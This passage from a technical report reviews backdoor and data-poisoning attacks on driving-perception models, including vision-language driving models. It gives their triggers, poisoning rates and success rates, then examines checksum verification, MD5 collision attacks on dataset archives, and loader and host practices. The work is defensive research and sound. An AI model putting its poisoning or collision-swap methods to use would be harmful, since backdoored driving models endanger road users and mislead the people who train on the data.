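The formula also counts cars that the model would have missed without the poisoning. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how often an unpoisoned detector misses a car with something bulky on its roof, so the object alone may account for part of the 92%. The attack succeeded less often on some models, with rates of 83% on PointPillars, a widely used detector, and 63% on VoxelNet, possibly because VoxelNet's training includes more data augmentation.

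A reviewer could easily spot a car without a box, so the researchers also built a version that leaves every real car's box alone. It adds clusters of points that the detector processes much like cars but that don't look like cars to people, and puts the trigger on those. This version succeeded 75% of the time. When 50 online participants marked all the vehicles in a sample of the poisoned scans, only 13.5% of their observations picked out the added clusters, so they rarely mistook them for unlabelled cars. The participants weren't asked to look for tampering, so the result doesn't measure how many would have noticed something odd.

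Zhang and colleagues then tried the attack on a road. They put a real object on the roof of a parked sedan and drove a car with a roof-mounted laser scanner towards the sedan, from 30 metres away to 5. The poisoned model missed the sedan in 96% of 187 scans. Replacing the object with one of a different shape or size cut the rate to 76%. When the sedan was moving, the model missed it in 95% of scans.

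In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) described an attacker who alters existing scans and labels in a public dataset, adds no new scans, and releases the result. They poisoned 15% of KITTI's 3,712 training scans, about 557, and either shrank or removed the bounding boxes of cars carrying the trigger, a small plate on the rear window that passes for a car sticker. Much of their work went into simulating how such a plate reflects laser light, because a model trained on unrealistic points may not react to the real object.

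They tested on about 500 samples they recorded themselves, with a scanner and camera arranged like KITTI's. The attack that shrinks boxes succeeded 90% to 94% of the time on three laser-based detectors, and 96% of the time on a fourth that also uses camera pictures, even though the attackers had not altered the pictures. Zhang and colleagues had suggested combining sensors as a defence, and this result counts against relying on it. The fourth detector did resist the removal attack better, which succeeded 58% of the time on it, compared with 95% on VoxelNet.

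The paper defines the success rate as the share of triggered samples on which the backdoor works or, for shrinking, as the proportion by which the boxes shrink. The main results probably rest on 49 cases, not all 500 samples. VoxelNet's 93.87% matches 46 of 49, and the combined detector's 95.91% matches 47 of 49. The rates for three viewing angles fit 11 of 12, 8 of 9 and 27 of 28, which also add up to 46 of 49.

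The attack still worked on VoxelNet at lower poisoning rates, succeeding 70% of the time at a 5% rate and 90% at a 10% rate. Against the combined detector, the success rates were 65% and 69%. Chaturvedi and colleagues reported that on clean data the models scored about 90% mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. They gave no score for an unpoisoned model, so the effect of poisoning on clean accuracy is unknown.

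They also rebuilt the 2022 attack and found that it succeeded only 34% to 43% of the time in their physical tests, compared with 96% originally. But they used their own small plate instead of a large object on the roof, so the low figure is weak evidence about the original attack.

### Correct labels on altered scans

An attacker who deletes or shrinks boxes leaves evidence in the labels. Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, used clean-label poisoning instead. They added a compact cluster of points to one car in each of 16 KITTI training frames out of 3,260 (0.5%) and left every label unchanged. They had first adjusted the cluster's shape until a substitute detector reported a car wherever the cluster appeared. The victim's detector is meant to learn to associate the cluster with cars, and then to report a car when the same cluster is on a person.

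In the test, the researchers added the cluster to 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists. They counted a success when the model stopped reporting the person and reported a car within 3 metres of the cluster:

(people replaced by a reported car) / (triggered people) × 100.

The model reported a car in place of 63% of pedestrians and 83% of cyclists, or 73% on average. It detected nothing in place of nearly all the others, so it failed to report the person in 99% of cases.

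It's unclear whether this is mainly a backdoor, because Parsons and Li didn't report what the cluster does to an unpoisoned detector. The cluster has 1,000 points, far more than a pedestrian normally returns, and adding them might hide a person from any detector. A control cluster of randomly placed points hid 100% of the pedestrians. Across 360 combinations of settings, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 15%, the share of people hidden changed much less than the share detected as cars. Parsons and Li also designed the cluster to fool a clean substitute model, as evasion attacks do, so some of the 73% could be evasion.

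Two results suggest that the poisoned training matters. The random control made the model mistake people for cars only 42% of the time, although the shape of the cluster alone could also explain that gap. The success rate rose with the poisoning rate, peaking at 83%. Testing the cluster on a clean model would have shown how much of the effect came from the 16 altered frames.

The model's mAP on clean data fell 6.1 points to 57.5. Parsons and Li attribute the drop to the extra training rather than the poison, because the random control lost 7.7 points under the same schedule. But the control was apparently trained on altered scans too. A model given the same extra training on clean KITTI would have separated the two causes.

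The attack transferred poorly to SECOND, a detector with a different internal design. Even with 10% of the training frames poisoned and a looser test, it made SECOND label 47.5% of people as cars, compared with 56.5% for the random control. When the researchers counted only confident detections, their cluster outperformed the control, 25.5% to 8%.

All of these experiments were digital. The paper sketches a physical version, but the object is about 0.4 metres across. The cluster that produced the 73% result started as a ball 2 metres across, and small clusters did badly in the paper's tests. The digital cluster also has the same number of points at any distance, whereas a real object returns fewer points the further away it is.

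Parsons and Li discuss defences but didn't test any. They argue that checking labels during data preparation is useless because the labels are correct. Methods that search for poison in a model's internal representations mostly assume one label per sample, and it is unclear how to apply them to a scan with a dozen boxes. A search for unusually bright reflections would also flag ordinary road signs. During driving, a filter could remove suspicious clusters from each scan, but it might also remove the few points that a distant pedestrian returns. They claim only that stopping the attack would require a defence built for it.

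These arguments are reasonable for a defender who has only the poisoned data. Someone who also had the official files would detect the added points much more easily by comparing file sizes. KITTI stores 16 bytes for each laser point, so 1,000 extra points make a scan file about 16 kB larger.

### Poisoned camera data

A world model predicts how a scene will develop, usually by generating the next frames of video. A second model can then plan a route from that prediction. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked such a pair, the video model VaViM and the planner VaVAM, which depends on it. The attacker can add poisoned video to the data used to adapt VaViM but can't change VaVAM's training data.

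One attack used nuScenes' front-camera footage, cut into 28,130 training windows of eight frames. The model sees the first four frames of each window and learns to predict the last four. In the poisoned windows, an oncoming delivery rider in yellow was edited into the first four frames, and the last four were left untouched. The frames the model learns to predict are therefore all genuine recordings, but the full sequence teaches it that riders like this one disappear. At a 5% poisoning rate, this took 1,500 edited images.

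For the video model, the attack success rate is the share of triggered test windows in which none of the four predicted frames shows the rider. For the planner, it is the share of windows in which the right action was to slow down or yield but the planner chose to keep going.

| | Clean model | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider erased from the prediction | 18.8% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
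| Planner keeps going | 17.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% |
| Both in the same window | 12.5% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

Shuai and colleagues report what the trigger does to an unpoisoned model, which the three laser studies don't. The difference between 18.8% and 92.5% is a much better measure of the poison's effect than 92.5% alone. They probably used few test cases, though. Eight of the nine rates in the table match whole numbers out of 80, and the paper's audit lists only 28 validation windows for the 5% setting.

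The backdoor also affected other road users. A rider in blue triggered it 34% of the time, and a yellow bicycle 40%. Shuai and colleagues present these figures, which are well below 92.5%, as evidence that the trigger is specific. But a model that misses a third of riders in blue would be dangerous even without an attacker, and a test with enough cyclists might expose the problem.

The researchers compared planned routes with what the car should have done. They didn't use a car in the experiment or test whether a simulated or real one would have hit anyone.

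Other researchers have attacked segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel in a camera image. *ConSeg* (2025) describes an attack, tested on 10,000 BDD100K images, that aims to make the model label people as sidewalk. Its success rate is the proportion of pixels that the attack changes, so one person close to the camera counts for more than several far away. For *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), Zhang, Tian and colleagues, who are not the group behind the 2022 laser study, trained about 500 models and found that six existing defences didn't reliably stop their attacks. The attacker alters a small share of the images and pixel labels without access to the victim's model. One variant works only when the trigger appears alongside a second condition, such as a car of a particular colour, so a tester who tried the trigger alone would see nothing wrong.

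### Why the benchmark score looks normal

Training on a poisoned copy reduces the average error

(1 − *ε*) × *E*_clean + *ε* × *E*_poisoned,

where *ε* is the poisoning rate and the two *E* terms are the model's average errors on the untouched and the altered samples. If the altered samples simply contradicted the others, the model would have to get worse at one group to get better at the other. The trigger removes the conflict. The model can apply one rule when the trigger is present and the normal rule when it isn't, so both errors can fall together. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, describe the result as a spurious correlation that the attacker has planted on purpose.

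A benchmark score can be thought of as an average too. If a share *q* of the test samples contains the trigger, the score is roughly

(1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*,

where *a* is the model's score on ordinary samples and *b* its score on triggered ones. In an ordinary test set, *q* is close to zero, so *b* could be anything without changing the result. Shuai and colleagues used 6,019 validation windows. Suppose three of them happened to contain a delivery rider in yellow and the poisoned model erased all three. That would affect 0.05% of the windows, which is less than the usual difference between two training runs.

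Submitting results to KITTI's leaderboard wouldn't reveal the poisoning either, since its test frames don't contain the trigger. Validation data from the same altered copy could be misleading, because if the attacker had also deleted its boxes for cars with the trigger, missing those cars would count as correct.

Some of the attacks reduced clean accuracy. The 2022 attack lowered recall by up to 7 points, and Parsons and Li's models lost roughly 5 to 9 points of mAP across their 360 settings. Someone who trains a standard detector on KITTI and compares the result with the published score might well notice a gap of 6 points, but they would probably suspect their own settings first. Someone training a new kind of model would have no published score to compare it with. The poisoned video models scored slightly better than the clean one on both the realism of their frames and the accuracy of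 the planned routes, perhaps because of ordinary variation between runs.

A benchmark that scores only accuracy can also miss a backdoor that delays a model's answers. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack on driving models that answer questions about a scene in words. When a certain kind of reflection appears in the picture, the poisoned model gives an extremely long answer, and the harm comes from the delay. Its accuracy on normal pictures doesn't noticeably change.

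*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an attack on DriveLM's questions and answers about nuScenes and adds a useful measure, the share of clean samples that trigger the backdoor by mistake. A backdoor that clean samples often trigger is easier to discover. But calculating that share requires knowing the planted answer, which only the attacker knows.

### Laboratory attacks and real downloads

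Someone who controls a mirror can change every file on it, so poisoning 15% of KITTI takes no more access than poisoning 0.5%. The attacker is limited by the risk that someone notices. A user who looks at 20 random frames has a 96% chance of seeing at least one altered frame if 15% are poisoned, and about a 10% chance if 0.5% are. The user may still not recognise an altered frame, especially if its labels are correct.

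The published rates also depend on the attacker knowing which frames the victim will train on. Chaturvedi and colleagues altered 15% of the usual training half of KITTI's 7,481 labelled frames. Toolkits divide those frames differently, so a mirror's operator would have to alter about 1,120 of them to poison 15% of the training set under any division. The 2022 attack added about 520 new scans. Doing this on a mirror would push the number of frames above the published total, so an attacker would have to replace existing scans instead.

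| Study | Training samples altered | What changes in the copy | Assumed knowledge of the victim's model | Trigger tried on a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | About 520 scans, added to 3,187 | Scans and boxes | Its architecture | Not reported |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | About 557 of 3,712 scans | Scans and boxes | None, but the laser's wavelength | Not reported |
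| Parsons and Li | 16 of 3,260 scans | Scans only | None, but common designs inform the substitute | Not reported |
| Shuai and colleagues | 5% of video windows | Images only | Not stated, tested on one public model | Yes, 18.8% |

An attacker who controls only an annotation file, such as a shared nuScenes info file, can delete, move or relabel any box but can't alter the scans or images. All four attacks in the table need altered scans or images. The closest equivalent would be to mislabel objects that already share some visible feature in the original recordings. That attack would depend on how many such objects the dataset contains, and none of the four studies tried it.

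Motion prediction models, which forecast where nearby vehicles will go, are an exception. Their training data is mostly lists of coordinates for vehicles and lanes, so a single derived file can contain everything the attack needs to change. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues altered the recorded path of one vehicle, gave it a harmful future path, and bent the lanes so that the new path looked like normal driving. They call the result clean-label because the path looks right to a reviewer, even though the attacker has changed it. The attacker has no access to the victim's model and prepares the poison on a substitute, which can have a different design.

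The laser studies mention public datasets or third-party distribution as possible routes for an attack, but the researchers poisoned local copies and trained on them directly. They didn't put a copy online, measure whether anyone would choose it, or pass it through the conversions that many users apply. Those conversions could weaken a trigger. Parsons and Li had to copy each point of their cluster four times because detectors discard some points before processing a scan, and a dataset converter that thinned the scans could have a similar effect. However, some of the users' choices are easier to predict when a dataset is popular. Many KITTI users start from the same few toolkits and detectors, so an attacker who prepares for those would often guess correctly.

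### Retraining on other data

A company that started from a public dataset would probably train its model further on recordings from its own cars. Whether a backdoor would survive that training is an open question, because neither the three laser studies nor Shuai and colleagues retrained a poisoned model on clean data. The existing results provide only indirect evidence.

Zhang and colleagues tried adding correct examples during training: scans of cars with various objects on their roofs and the boxes left in place, as many as there were poisoned scans. The attack's success rate fell from 94% to 77%, and to 72% when they used only objects of the same general shape as the trigger. The attack still worked most of the time, even though the defender had guessed that the trigger would be something on the roof. More correct examples might have worked better, but the paper doesn't report a test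 with more.

Mixing datasets dilutes the poison. If a lab trained on Chaturvedi and colleagues' 3,712 KITTI scans together with nuScenes' 28,130 training frames, the 557 altered scans would be 1.7% of the total instead of 15%. At 2%, the 2022 attack still succeeded more than half the time, while the newer one has no published result below 5%. Parsons and Li's 16 frames would make up 0.05% of the total, half the lowest rate they tried. The two datasets also come from different laser scanners, which may matter as much as the share of poisoned data.

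Training a separate component on clean data doesn't remove the problem. Shuai and colleagues froze the poisoned video model and trained the planner on untouched routes, but the planner kept going towards the erased rider in 90.3% of triggered windows. It had learned to rely on the video model's predictions, which were usually right. Checking only the planner's data would not reveal the poisoning.

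Starting from a trustworthy model doesn't protect a lab. Parsons and Li took a standard detector trained on clean KITTI and continued its training on the poisoned copy for the equivalent of about 40 passes through the data. Later training can therefore change what a detector has learned, and clean data might weaken a backdoor in the same way. Researchers would have to test a poisoned detector before and after retraining to learn how much clean data that would take and whether the trigger would still work at a lower rate.

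## What checksums prove and where they fail

A poisoned copy of a dataset affects only the people who train on it. The easiest way to check whether a copy matches the publisher's is to compare digests. A laptop can compute the digest of KITTI's 5.6 MB object label archive in a fraction of a second, but users often lack a trustworthy digest to compare it with.

### The comparison step by step

The publisher computes the digest *h* = *H*(*x*) of the finished archive *x*, where *H* is a hash function such as MD5 or SHA-256, and posts *h* for users. A user who downloads a file *x*′ computes *H*(*x*′). If the result differs from *h* in even one character, the files differ, and a loader that includes the check stops with an error instead of unpacking the download. If the digests match, the user can treat the files as identical, unless someone has made two different files with the same digest.

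A matching checksum shows only that the user's copy has the same bytes as the copy used to compute the checksum. It is not evidence that the labels are correct or that the person who computed the checksum was honest.

People who compare digests by eye may check only the first few characters, which makes the check much weaker. Each character stands for four bits, so eight characters hold 32 bits. An attacker who had to match only those eight could try about 4 billion variants of an altered archive, each with slightly different bytes at the end, in minutes on an ordinary computer. Software avoids the problem by comparing the whole string. roboticlab.eu's *iseAuto Training Dataset*, a download page for recordings from a driverless shuttle, gives the command `md5sum -c FILENAME.md5`, which reads the expected digest from a file, computes the digest of the download and reports whether they match.

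### Collisions and second preimages

Digests have a fixed length and files can be any length, so many different files must share each digest. MD5 has 2¹²⁸ possible digests and SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶. The check is useful only while nobody can find two files with the same digest. How hard that is depends on whether the attacker can choose both files.

In a second-preimage attack, the attacker is given a file *x* and has to find a different file *x*′ with *H*(*x*′) = *H*(*x*). If the digest has *n* bits, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the attacker needs about 2ⁿ attempts. In a collision attack, the attacker can choose both files and only needs two different ones with the same digest. This is much easier because each new file could match any of the earlier ones. After *k* attempts the attacker has about *k*²/2 pairs, so a match becomes likely at around 2^(*n*/2) attempts.

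Those figures assume that the hash function has no weaknesses, and MD5 has serious ones. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published MD5 collisions in 2004, and other researchers have since found ways to produce them with far less computation. In the table, a step is one run of the function's core on a 64-byte block.

| | Cost of a collision | Cost of a second preimage |
|---|---|---|
| MD5 | About 2¹⁸ steps, under a second on a laptop. About 2³⁹ steps, or hours, if the two files have to begin with different content of the attacker's choice | About 2¹²³ steps, far out of reach |
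| SHA-256 | About 2¹²⁸ steps, far out of reach | About 2²⁵⁶ steps, far out of reach |

A billion computers, each running a billion steps a second, would need about 340 billion years for 2¹²³ steps. A known shortcut for very long files would cut the work for KITTI's 12.6 GB image archive to about 2¹⁰² steps, which would still take the same computers about 160,000 years.

An attacker who steals the key to a storage bucket and alters KITTI's labels did not choose the original archive's contents. To make the altered archive match a published digest, they need a second preimage (a different file with the same digest as the original), which even MD5 prevents. An old list of MD5 digests is therefore still useful against outsiders.

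A dishonest packager needs only a collision. Suppose someone converts nuScenes to a convenient format and prepares two archives with the same MD5 digest, one clean and one poisoned. They publish the clean one. A careful reviewer compares it with the official data, finds nothing wrong and records its digest in a popular toolkit. The packager then replaces the clean archive with the poisoned one, and the toolkit accepts it. Making the digests match requires some filler bytes, but archives and binary scan files have room for a few hundred that nobody would look at.

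The collision trick is worthwhile only if somebody inspects the clean version. Otherwise the packager can publish the poisoned archive with its own correct digest, and SHA-256 would be no better than MD5. Collisions still matter in practice. In 2012, security analysts found that the spying malware Flame had used an MD5 collision to pass as software signed by Microsoft. Anyone publishing a new list of digests should use SHA-256, which takes users almost no extra effort.

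### What the loaders compare

Most people rely on the software that downloads the data instead of running these commands themselves, and KITTI's loaders differ a lot in what they check.

As of August 2026, PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.kitti* has no checksum for the image archive or the label archive it downloads. If the user already has the data, the loader checks only that the image and label folders exist, so it would accept altered files or even empty folders.

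The download function that PyTorch's loader calls can take an expected digest. TorchUncertainty, a library for measuring how unsure a model is of its answers, uses this option when it loads KITTI depth-estimation data from the same bucket. Its *Source code for torch_uncertainty.datasets.kitti* includes an MD5 digest for the archive of depth labels and another for the project's GitHub-hosted list of KITTI's raw recordings, but it sets the digest to "None" for the recordings themselves, which contain the photographs.

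That leaves the photographs open to an attacker who alters pictures and leaves the labels alone, as in the clean-label attacks. The list's digest ensures that users request the right recordings but does not verify the recordings that arrive. Once the data is on disk, TorchUncertainty only counts the image files, expecting 42,949 for training and 3,426 for validation, so someone with access to a lab's shared disk could replace any of the pictures without changing the count. The loader also skips the download and the digest check if it finds a temporary folder left over from an earlier run.

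TensorFlow's dataset library has the most thorough system. It keeps a list of expected digests and stops with an error when a download doesn't match. People who maintain datasets outside the library can supply a folder with their own digests, which takes effect when a user imports the dataset. KITTI is in the library's own catalogue, where contributors are supposed to register digests for every download, so its archives should have them. The catalogue's release notes attribute version 3.2.0 of the KITTI dataset to an updated development kit (KITTI's documentation and evaluation code). This is consistent with registered digests, because a changed kit would have failed the check and forced a new release, although the developers could have had another reason. Users who depend on the check can look for KITTI's entries in the library's public source code.

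Other software checks for damage but not tampering. The script that Qureshi gives students tests the KITTI road archives for corruption and then counts the files, including 289 training images and 384 label images. ZIP archives contain a short error-detecting code for each file, which software can use to detect a truncated download. But anyone who alters a file and zips it again with an ordinary program gets a new, correct code. If Qureshi posted the digests of the two archives on the course page, students could confirm that the local mirror has the same data.

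### What the publishers post

The public pages describing the KITTI, Waymo Open and nuScenes files give no digests. KITTI's home page has none, and its raw-data page offers only a download script, calibration files and links to other people's tools. Waymo lists its versions and links to the files. The AWS entry for nuScenes has no digests, but the download list on Motional's website, which requires a login, may include them. The AWS entry describes the dataset as "Finalized", so a single list of digests would probably stay valid permanently.

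The uploader of a Hugging Face mirror of the BDD100K video archive gives an MD5 digest for the original archive and SHA-256 digests for the 19 parts, but does not say whether Berkeley published the MD5 digest or the uploader computed it.

Google's cloud storage, which hosts Waymo's dataset, keeps a checksum with every file, and Google's copying tools automatically compare it with the downloaded file to detect a damaged transfer. The check would not detect a file that someone had replaced in the bucket, because the storage system would compute a new checksum for the replacement.

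Publishing a list of checksums takes little effort, and the makers of some smaller datasets have done it. Naver Labs Europe's *Virtual KITTI 2 Dataset*, a computer-generated counterpart to some of KITTI's scenes, comes in nine archives, and its download page links to a list of their MD5 digests.

Until KITTI publishes its own list of digests, users can take them from someone else's copy. *KITTI 3D Object Detection* (2022) is a deposit from Ho Chi Minh City University of Technology on Zenodo, a repository for research data. It contains the image and label archives that its depositors downloaded from KITTI's website, and Zenodo displays an MD5 digest for each. The deposit's description swaps the two file names, but the sizes show that the 12.6 GB archive holds the images and the 5.6 MB archive holds the labels.

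These digests are useful because they date from September 2022, four years before KITTI's maintainers restored their servers from a backup. Anyone can download the two archives from KITTI today and compare their digests. If they match, the official files are the same as in 2022, unless someone found a second preimage or the depositors were complicit. A match wouldn't show what people downloaded in August and early September 2026, since the restoration could have undone a change. People who downloaded the data in those weeks would have to compute the digests of their own copies, if they kept them.

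### An altered label file and an honest repackaging

Take the label archive, whose MD5 digest on Zenodo begins with c846a160, and suppose that a lab has three copies from different places.

The first came from a mirror that serves KITTI's archive unchanged. Its digest matches Zenodo's in all 32 characters, and the lab can use it.

In another copy, someone has deleted the line for the invented pedestrian 15 metres ahead of the car. They removed 86 characters and a line break from one of the 7,481 text files, then zipped everything again. The new archive's digest looks nothing like c846a160, because changing even one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output. The lab can't tell from the digest how large the change was or where it is.

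A colleague made the remaining copy by unpacking the official archive on a shared disk and zipping it again to send to a student, without altering any labels. The student's archive still has a new digest, because ZIP files record a modification time for each file and can use different compression settings, so two archives with identical contents usually differ in their bytes. The colleague's copy and the attacker's both fail to match the official digest, and the archive digest alone can't show which one was tampered with.

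The lab can tell the colleague's copy from the attacker's by unpacking each archive and computing a digest for every label file. All 7,481 digests from the colleague's copy match those from the official archive. In the attacker's copy, one digest differs, and its file name identifies the frame with the missing pedestrian. A publisher could offer a list of these SHA-256 digests and file names, about 0.6 MB in size, alongside the archive's digest.

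| Copy of KITTI's labels | Digest of the archive | Digests of the label files | Values in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Matches | All match | Same |
| One pedestrian deleted | Differs | One differs | One object missing |
| Zipped again by a colleague | Differs | All match | Same |
| Saved with Windows line breaks | Differs | All differ | Same |
| Converted to YOLO format | Differs | Nothing to compare | Same after rounding, apart from whatever the converter left out |

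Windows and Linux programs mark the end of a line differently, so a text editor can change the digest of every label file without changing any numbers. The lab would then have to compare the values, as with the YOLO conversion and its moved pedestrian.

Converted datasets have this problem permanently. The KITTI copy that Hugging Face hosts as Parquet tables has no official counterpart with the same bytes. KITTI's raw-data page links to two tools that convert its recordings to the format used by the Robot Operating System, a common framework for robot software, and their output has no official counterpart either. If the converter is public, a user can run it on verified official files and compare the output with the shared copy. This works only when the converter produces identical bytes each time, and many don't, for example because they write the conversion time into the file.

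### Digests stored beside the data

An intruder who can replace an archive can usually also replace a checksum file stored next to it. The iseAuto page provides checksum files for users to download into the same folder as the data. Naver Labs Europe links to its MD5 list and its archives from the same page. The BDD100K mirror keeps the MD5 file, the SHA-256 file and the 19 parts in one repository, so anyone with a write token for it could change them all and every check would still pass.

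Checksum lists detect damaged downloads, as well as tampering by an attacker who can change the archives but not the list. KITTI could benefit from this more than most publishers because its website and its Amazon bucket are separate systems. If the maintainers posted digests on the website for the files in the bucket, an intruder would need access to both systems to change a file undetected. A digital signature on the list would protect it wherever it was stored.

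Digests inside download software are harder to replace because users get them separately from the data. An attacker who altered the depth labels in KITTI's bucket would also have to alter TorchUncertainty's code to get them past its check. Attackers do sometimes get into such code. In the Ultralytics compromise they added a cryptocurrency miner, and they could have removed a check just as easily.

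However, many of those digests don't come from the publisher. Where a publisher posts none, the developer of a loader downloads the file once and records its digest. Every later user then knows they have the same file as the developer. If that file was poisoned, the loader would accept only the poisoned version and reject the clean one after the publisher restored it.

The SHA-256 digest that Hugging Face computes for each large uploaded file has the same limit. The user minhbui uploaded *bdd5k / BDD5ktrain.zip*, whose name suggests that it contains 5,000 training samples from BDD100K. The archive is 9.88 MB, but going by the size of the full image download, 5,000 BDD100K images should take up about 350 MB. The archive therefore holds either much smaller pictures or something other than pictures, and the digest doesn't reveal which.

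Large files also give people a reason to skip the check. Under the instructions for the BDD100K videos, users join the 19 parts into one archive of more than 1,800 GiB and then compute its MD5 digest. Joining the parts doubles the disk space used, and reading the archive from a hard disk at 150 MB per second takes about three and a half hours. Checking each part against the SHA-256 list as it arrives needs no extra space and shows which part to download again.

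### Honest changes that break the check

lgeiger, in *Checksums for oxford_flowers102 changed*, reported to TensorFlow's developers that a dataset of flower photographs from the University of Oxford no longer loaded. The digest of Oxford's archive had changed, so the library refused to unpack it. The report doesn't explain the change, and nothing suggests an attack.

The library's error message lists possible causes of a wrong digest: the website may be down, Google Drive may be rejecting requests, or the dataset's makers may have updated their files. Tampering is not on the list. The instructions for an updated file are to open an issue or submit a fix that replaces the recorded digest with the new one. If the archive had been poisoned, a developer who made that change without finding out why the file had changed would cause the library to accept the poisoned version.

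The message is a reasonable guide to what usually goes wrong. Digest checks fail for innocent reasons much more often than for malicious ones, and people who see many false alarms stop investigating them. Before replacing a digest, a developer could ask the publisher whether the change was intentional and compare the new archive with the old one. Maintainers have a good reason to keep old archives, since the comparison is impossible without them.

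Checksums should produce few false alarms on KITTI now. Its makers changed released data at least seven times between July 2012 and February 2015. For example, they corrected boxes and occlusion labels in the raw recordings, and in October 2013 they replaced the car's position files, which had caused errors in calculated speeds. Their changelog since February 2015 lists new benchmarks and scoring changes, but no corrections to existing labels or images. A mismatch in one of the old KITTI archives would therefore deserve investigation.

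Waymo's data changes more often. The company improved several kinds of labels in May and December 2022 and again in March 2024, when it described the faults as "several small errors". In October 2024 it corrected the timing of traffic lights in the Motion data, but the leaderboards still used version 1.2, so researchers had a reason to keep the older files. A useful list of Waymo digests would need a separate entry for each version. Even that wouldn't always be enough, since Waymo added runs to the End-to-End data without changing the version number. The release notes can help explain a mismatch. If a new copy of the Perception data differs from the old one mainly in motorcyclist labels, that fits the March 2024 note, but missing pedestrians would not.

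An add-on can make a correctly installed dataset fail a check in the same way. The official nuScenes labels for individual laser points include their own version of the file that lists object categories. According to MMDetection3D, this version overwrites the one in the main dataset without affecting 3D object detection, so comparing every file with the original release would show a mismatch.

The list of digests can change too. The activity log for Dur360BEV-Extended, a driving dataset hosted by Durham University (2025), shows that a user updated the MD5 checksums at least twice. Someone with the earlier list and someone with the later one would disagree about which files were good. The record also has a notice that the file has not been audited, which probably means the repository has not yet recomputed its digest to check that the stored copy is intact.

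### Digests for lists of links

A digest can also protect a dataset that consists of web addresses. Carlini and colleagues proposed that the maintainer store, with each address and caption, the SHA-256 digest of the picture at the time of indexing. The downloading program computes the digest of whatever the address returns and discards the picture if the digests don't match. Someone who buys an expired domain then can't substitute a different picture without finding a second preimage, which is a different file with the same digest.

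When Carlini and colleagues began, only PubFig and FaceScrub, two old collections of celebrity faces, had digests for their pictures. Neither had an official download program, so the researchers looked at the six most popular unofficial scripts for each, and only one of the six checked the digests. For FaceScrub, that script checked them by default, but PubFig's users had to run a separate script. LAION had published digests for LAION-5B, but it had computed them from the text of the address and the caption, so replacing a picture would not have changed them.

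The researchers added optional SHA-256 verification to img2dataset, an existing downloader that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Six datasets have since added digests, including LAION-400M and both Conceptual Captions collections, but users still have to turn verification on.

Requiring exact digest matches discards many harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions 3M and downloaded the pictures again from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same digest. Websites routinely resize, crop and re-encode images, which changes the digest. Keeping only exact matches would discard 62% of the pictures still online and leave a third of the original dataset.

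A perceptual hash gives similar values for pictures that look alike, so it would keep more images than a checksum does. COYO-700M has one for every image. Carlini and colleagues rejected perceptual hashes because an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash is close enough to the original's. They concluded that avoiding such a large loss of data would require a new kind of defence.

The pictures in official archives such as KITTI's don't change when a website's owner redesigns a page, so checking them against an exact digest would reject almost no honest downloads. But the check still assumes, for driving datasets too, that the maintainer is honest and that nobody has tampered with the list of digests. A thief with the maintainer's password could change a caption or a KITTI label and publish a matching digest.

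### Errors older than the digest

A matching digest shows only that a file hasn't changed since the digest was computed. LAION now publishes digests for LAION-400M, but nobody kept the original pictures, so the digests presumably come from a later download. If someone had bought a domain that hosted some of the pictures and replaced them before that download, the replacements would pass the check and the originals would fail.

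For driving data, all the labelling happens before the digest is computed. Fong and colleagues describe the nuScenes process in more detail than most publishers do. To save time, annotators marked an object in some frames and software interpolated the boxes between them, so one badly placed box could shift several others. After reviewing the tracks, Motional's team corrected vehicles whose front was labelled on the wrong side and individually checked objects of unusual size, many of which were construction vehicles.

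These checks only examine objects that have boxes. The team's main chance of noticing a missing box was in the videos they rendered of each scene. An annotator who wanted to sabotage the data would therefore have been more likely to escape notice by leaving out a few pedestrians than by moving their boxes. There is no evidence that anyone did this. The team also discarded boxes that contained no laser or radar points, so a person visible in a photograph may lack a box because of that rule.

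KITTI's makers released only those object tracks in the raw data that had passed a third round of human validation. This should have removed many mistakes, but it would have been less likely to catch one that three people were all inclined to make, such as overlooking a cyclist in deep shade.

Faults from this stage can pass into later official releases. To label the 1.1 billion laser points in nuScenes, Motional's team first gave the points inside each 3D box that box's class. People then labelled the remaining points by hand and corrected doubtful ones, such as those where a vehicle's wheels meet the road. The points on a pedestrian without a box would have started unlabelled, and an annotator would have had to notice them among those of the pavement and the buildings behind.

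## Curated hosting, signatures and provenance records

A list of digests protects a dataset only if people who can change the data can't also change the list, which depends on who runs the host. A curated host restricts who can write to a dataset, keeps fixed versions of it, logs changes and names a person responsible for the files. On an open hub, anyone with an account can publish a dataset, and most of these jobs fall to the uploader.

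### Four kinds of host

Durham University keeps two of its own driving datasets in its research repository. *MD5 file checksums for Dur360BEV research data collection 2024-03-12* (E and Breckon, 2025) provides the checksums for Dur360BEV, which uses a 360-degree camera, as a separate item with a permanent identifier and a named depositor. A public log lists eight updates by two people, the latest probably in June 2025, three months after the upload. The log doesn't show what they changed, but a user whose copy fails the check knows whom to ask.

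*MD5 file checksums for DurLAR research data collection 2021-12-09* (Breckon, 2022) did the same for an earlier set of laser scans. The repository can also audit its files, presumably by recomputing their digests, but it had not yet audited DurLAR's checksum list about three years after the upload.

PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data, attaches its file digests to a numbered release. The SHA-256 list for version 1.0.1 of PhysioNet's *KINECAL* is 107 MB, which suggests close to a million files. If every release has its own list, a correction can't silently replace the old files. In some other repositories, depositors don't have to make a list. Dataverse, software that many universities use, adds an MD5 checksum to each uploaded file, according to its *Dataset + File Management* guide.

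KITTI and nuScenes also distribute their files from cloud buckets, which probably only a few people can write to. Amazon lets a bucket's owner keep old versions and log every access, but outsiders can't tell whether the owners of these two buckets do either.

| Host | Who can replace a file | Digests for users | Public record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
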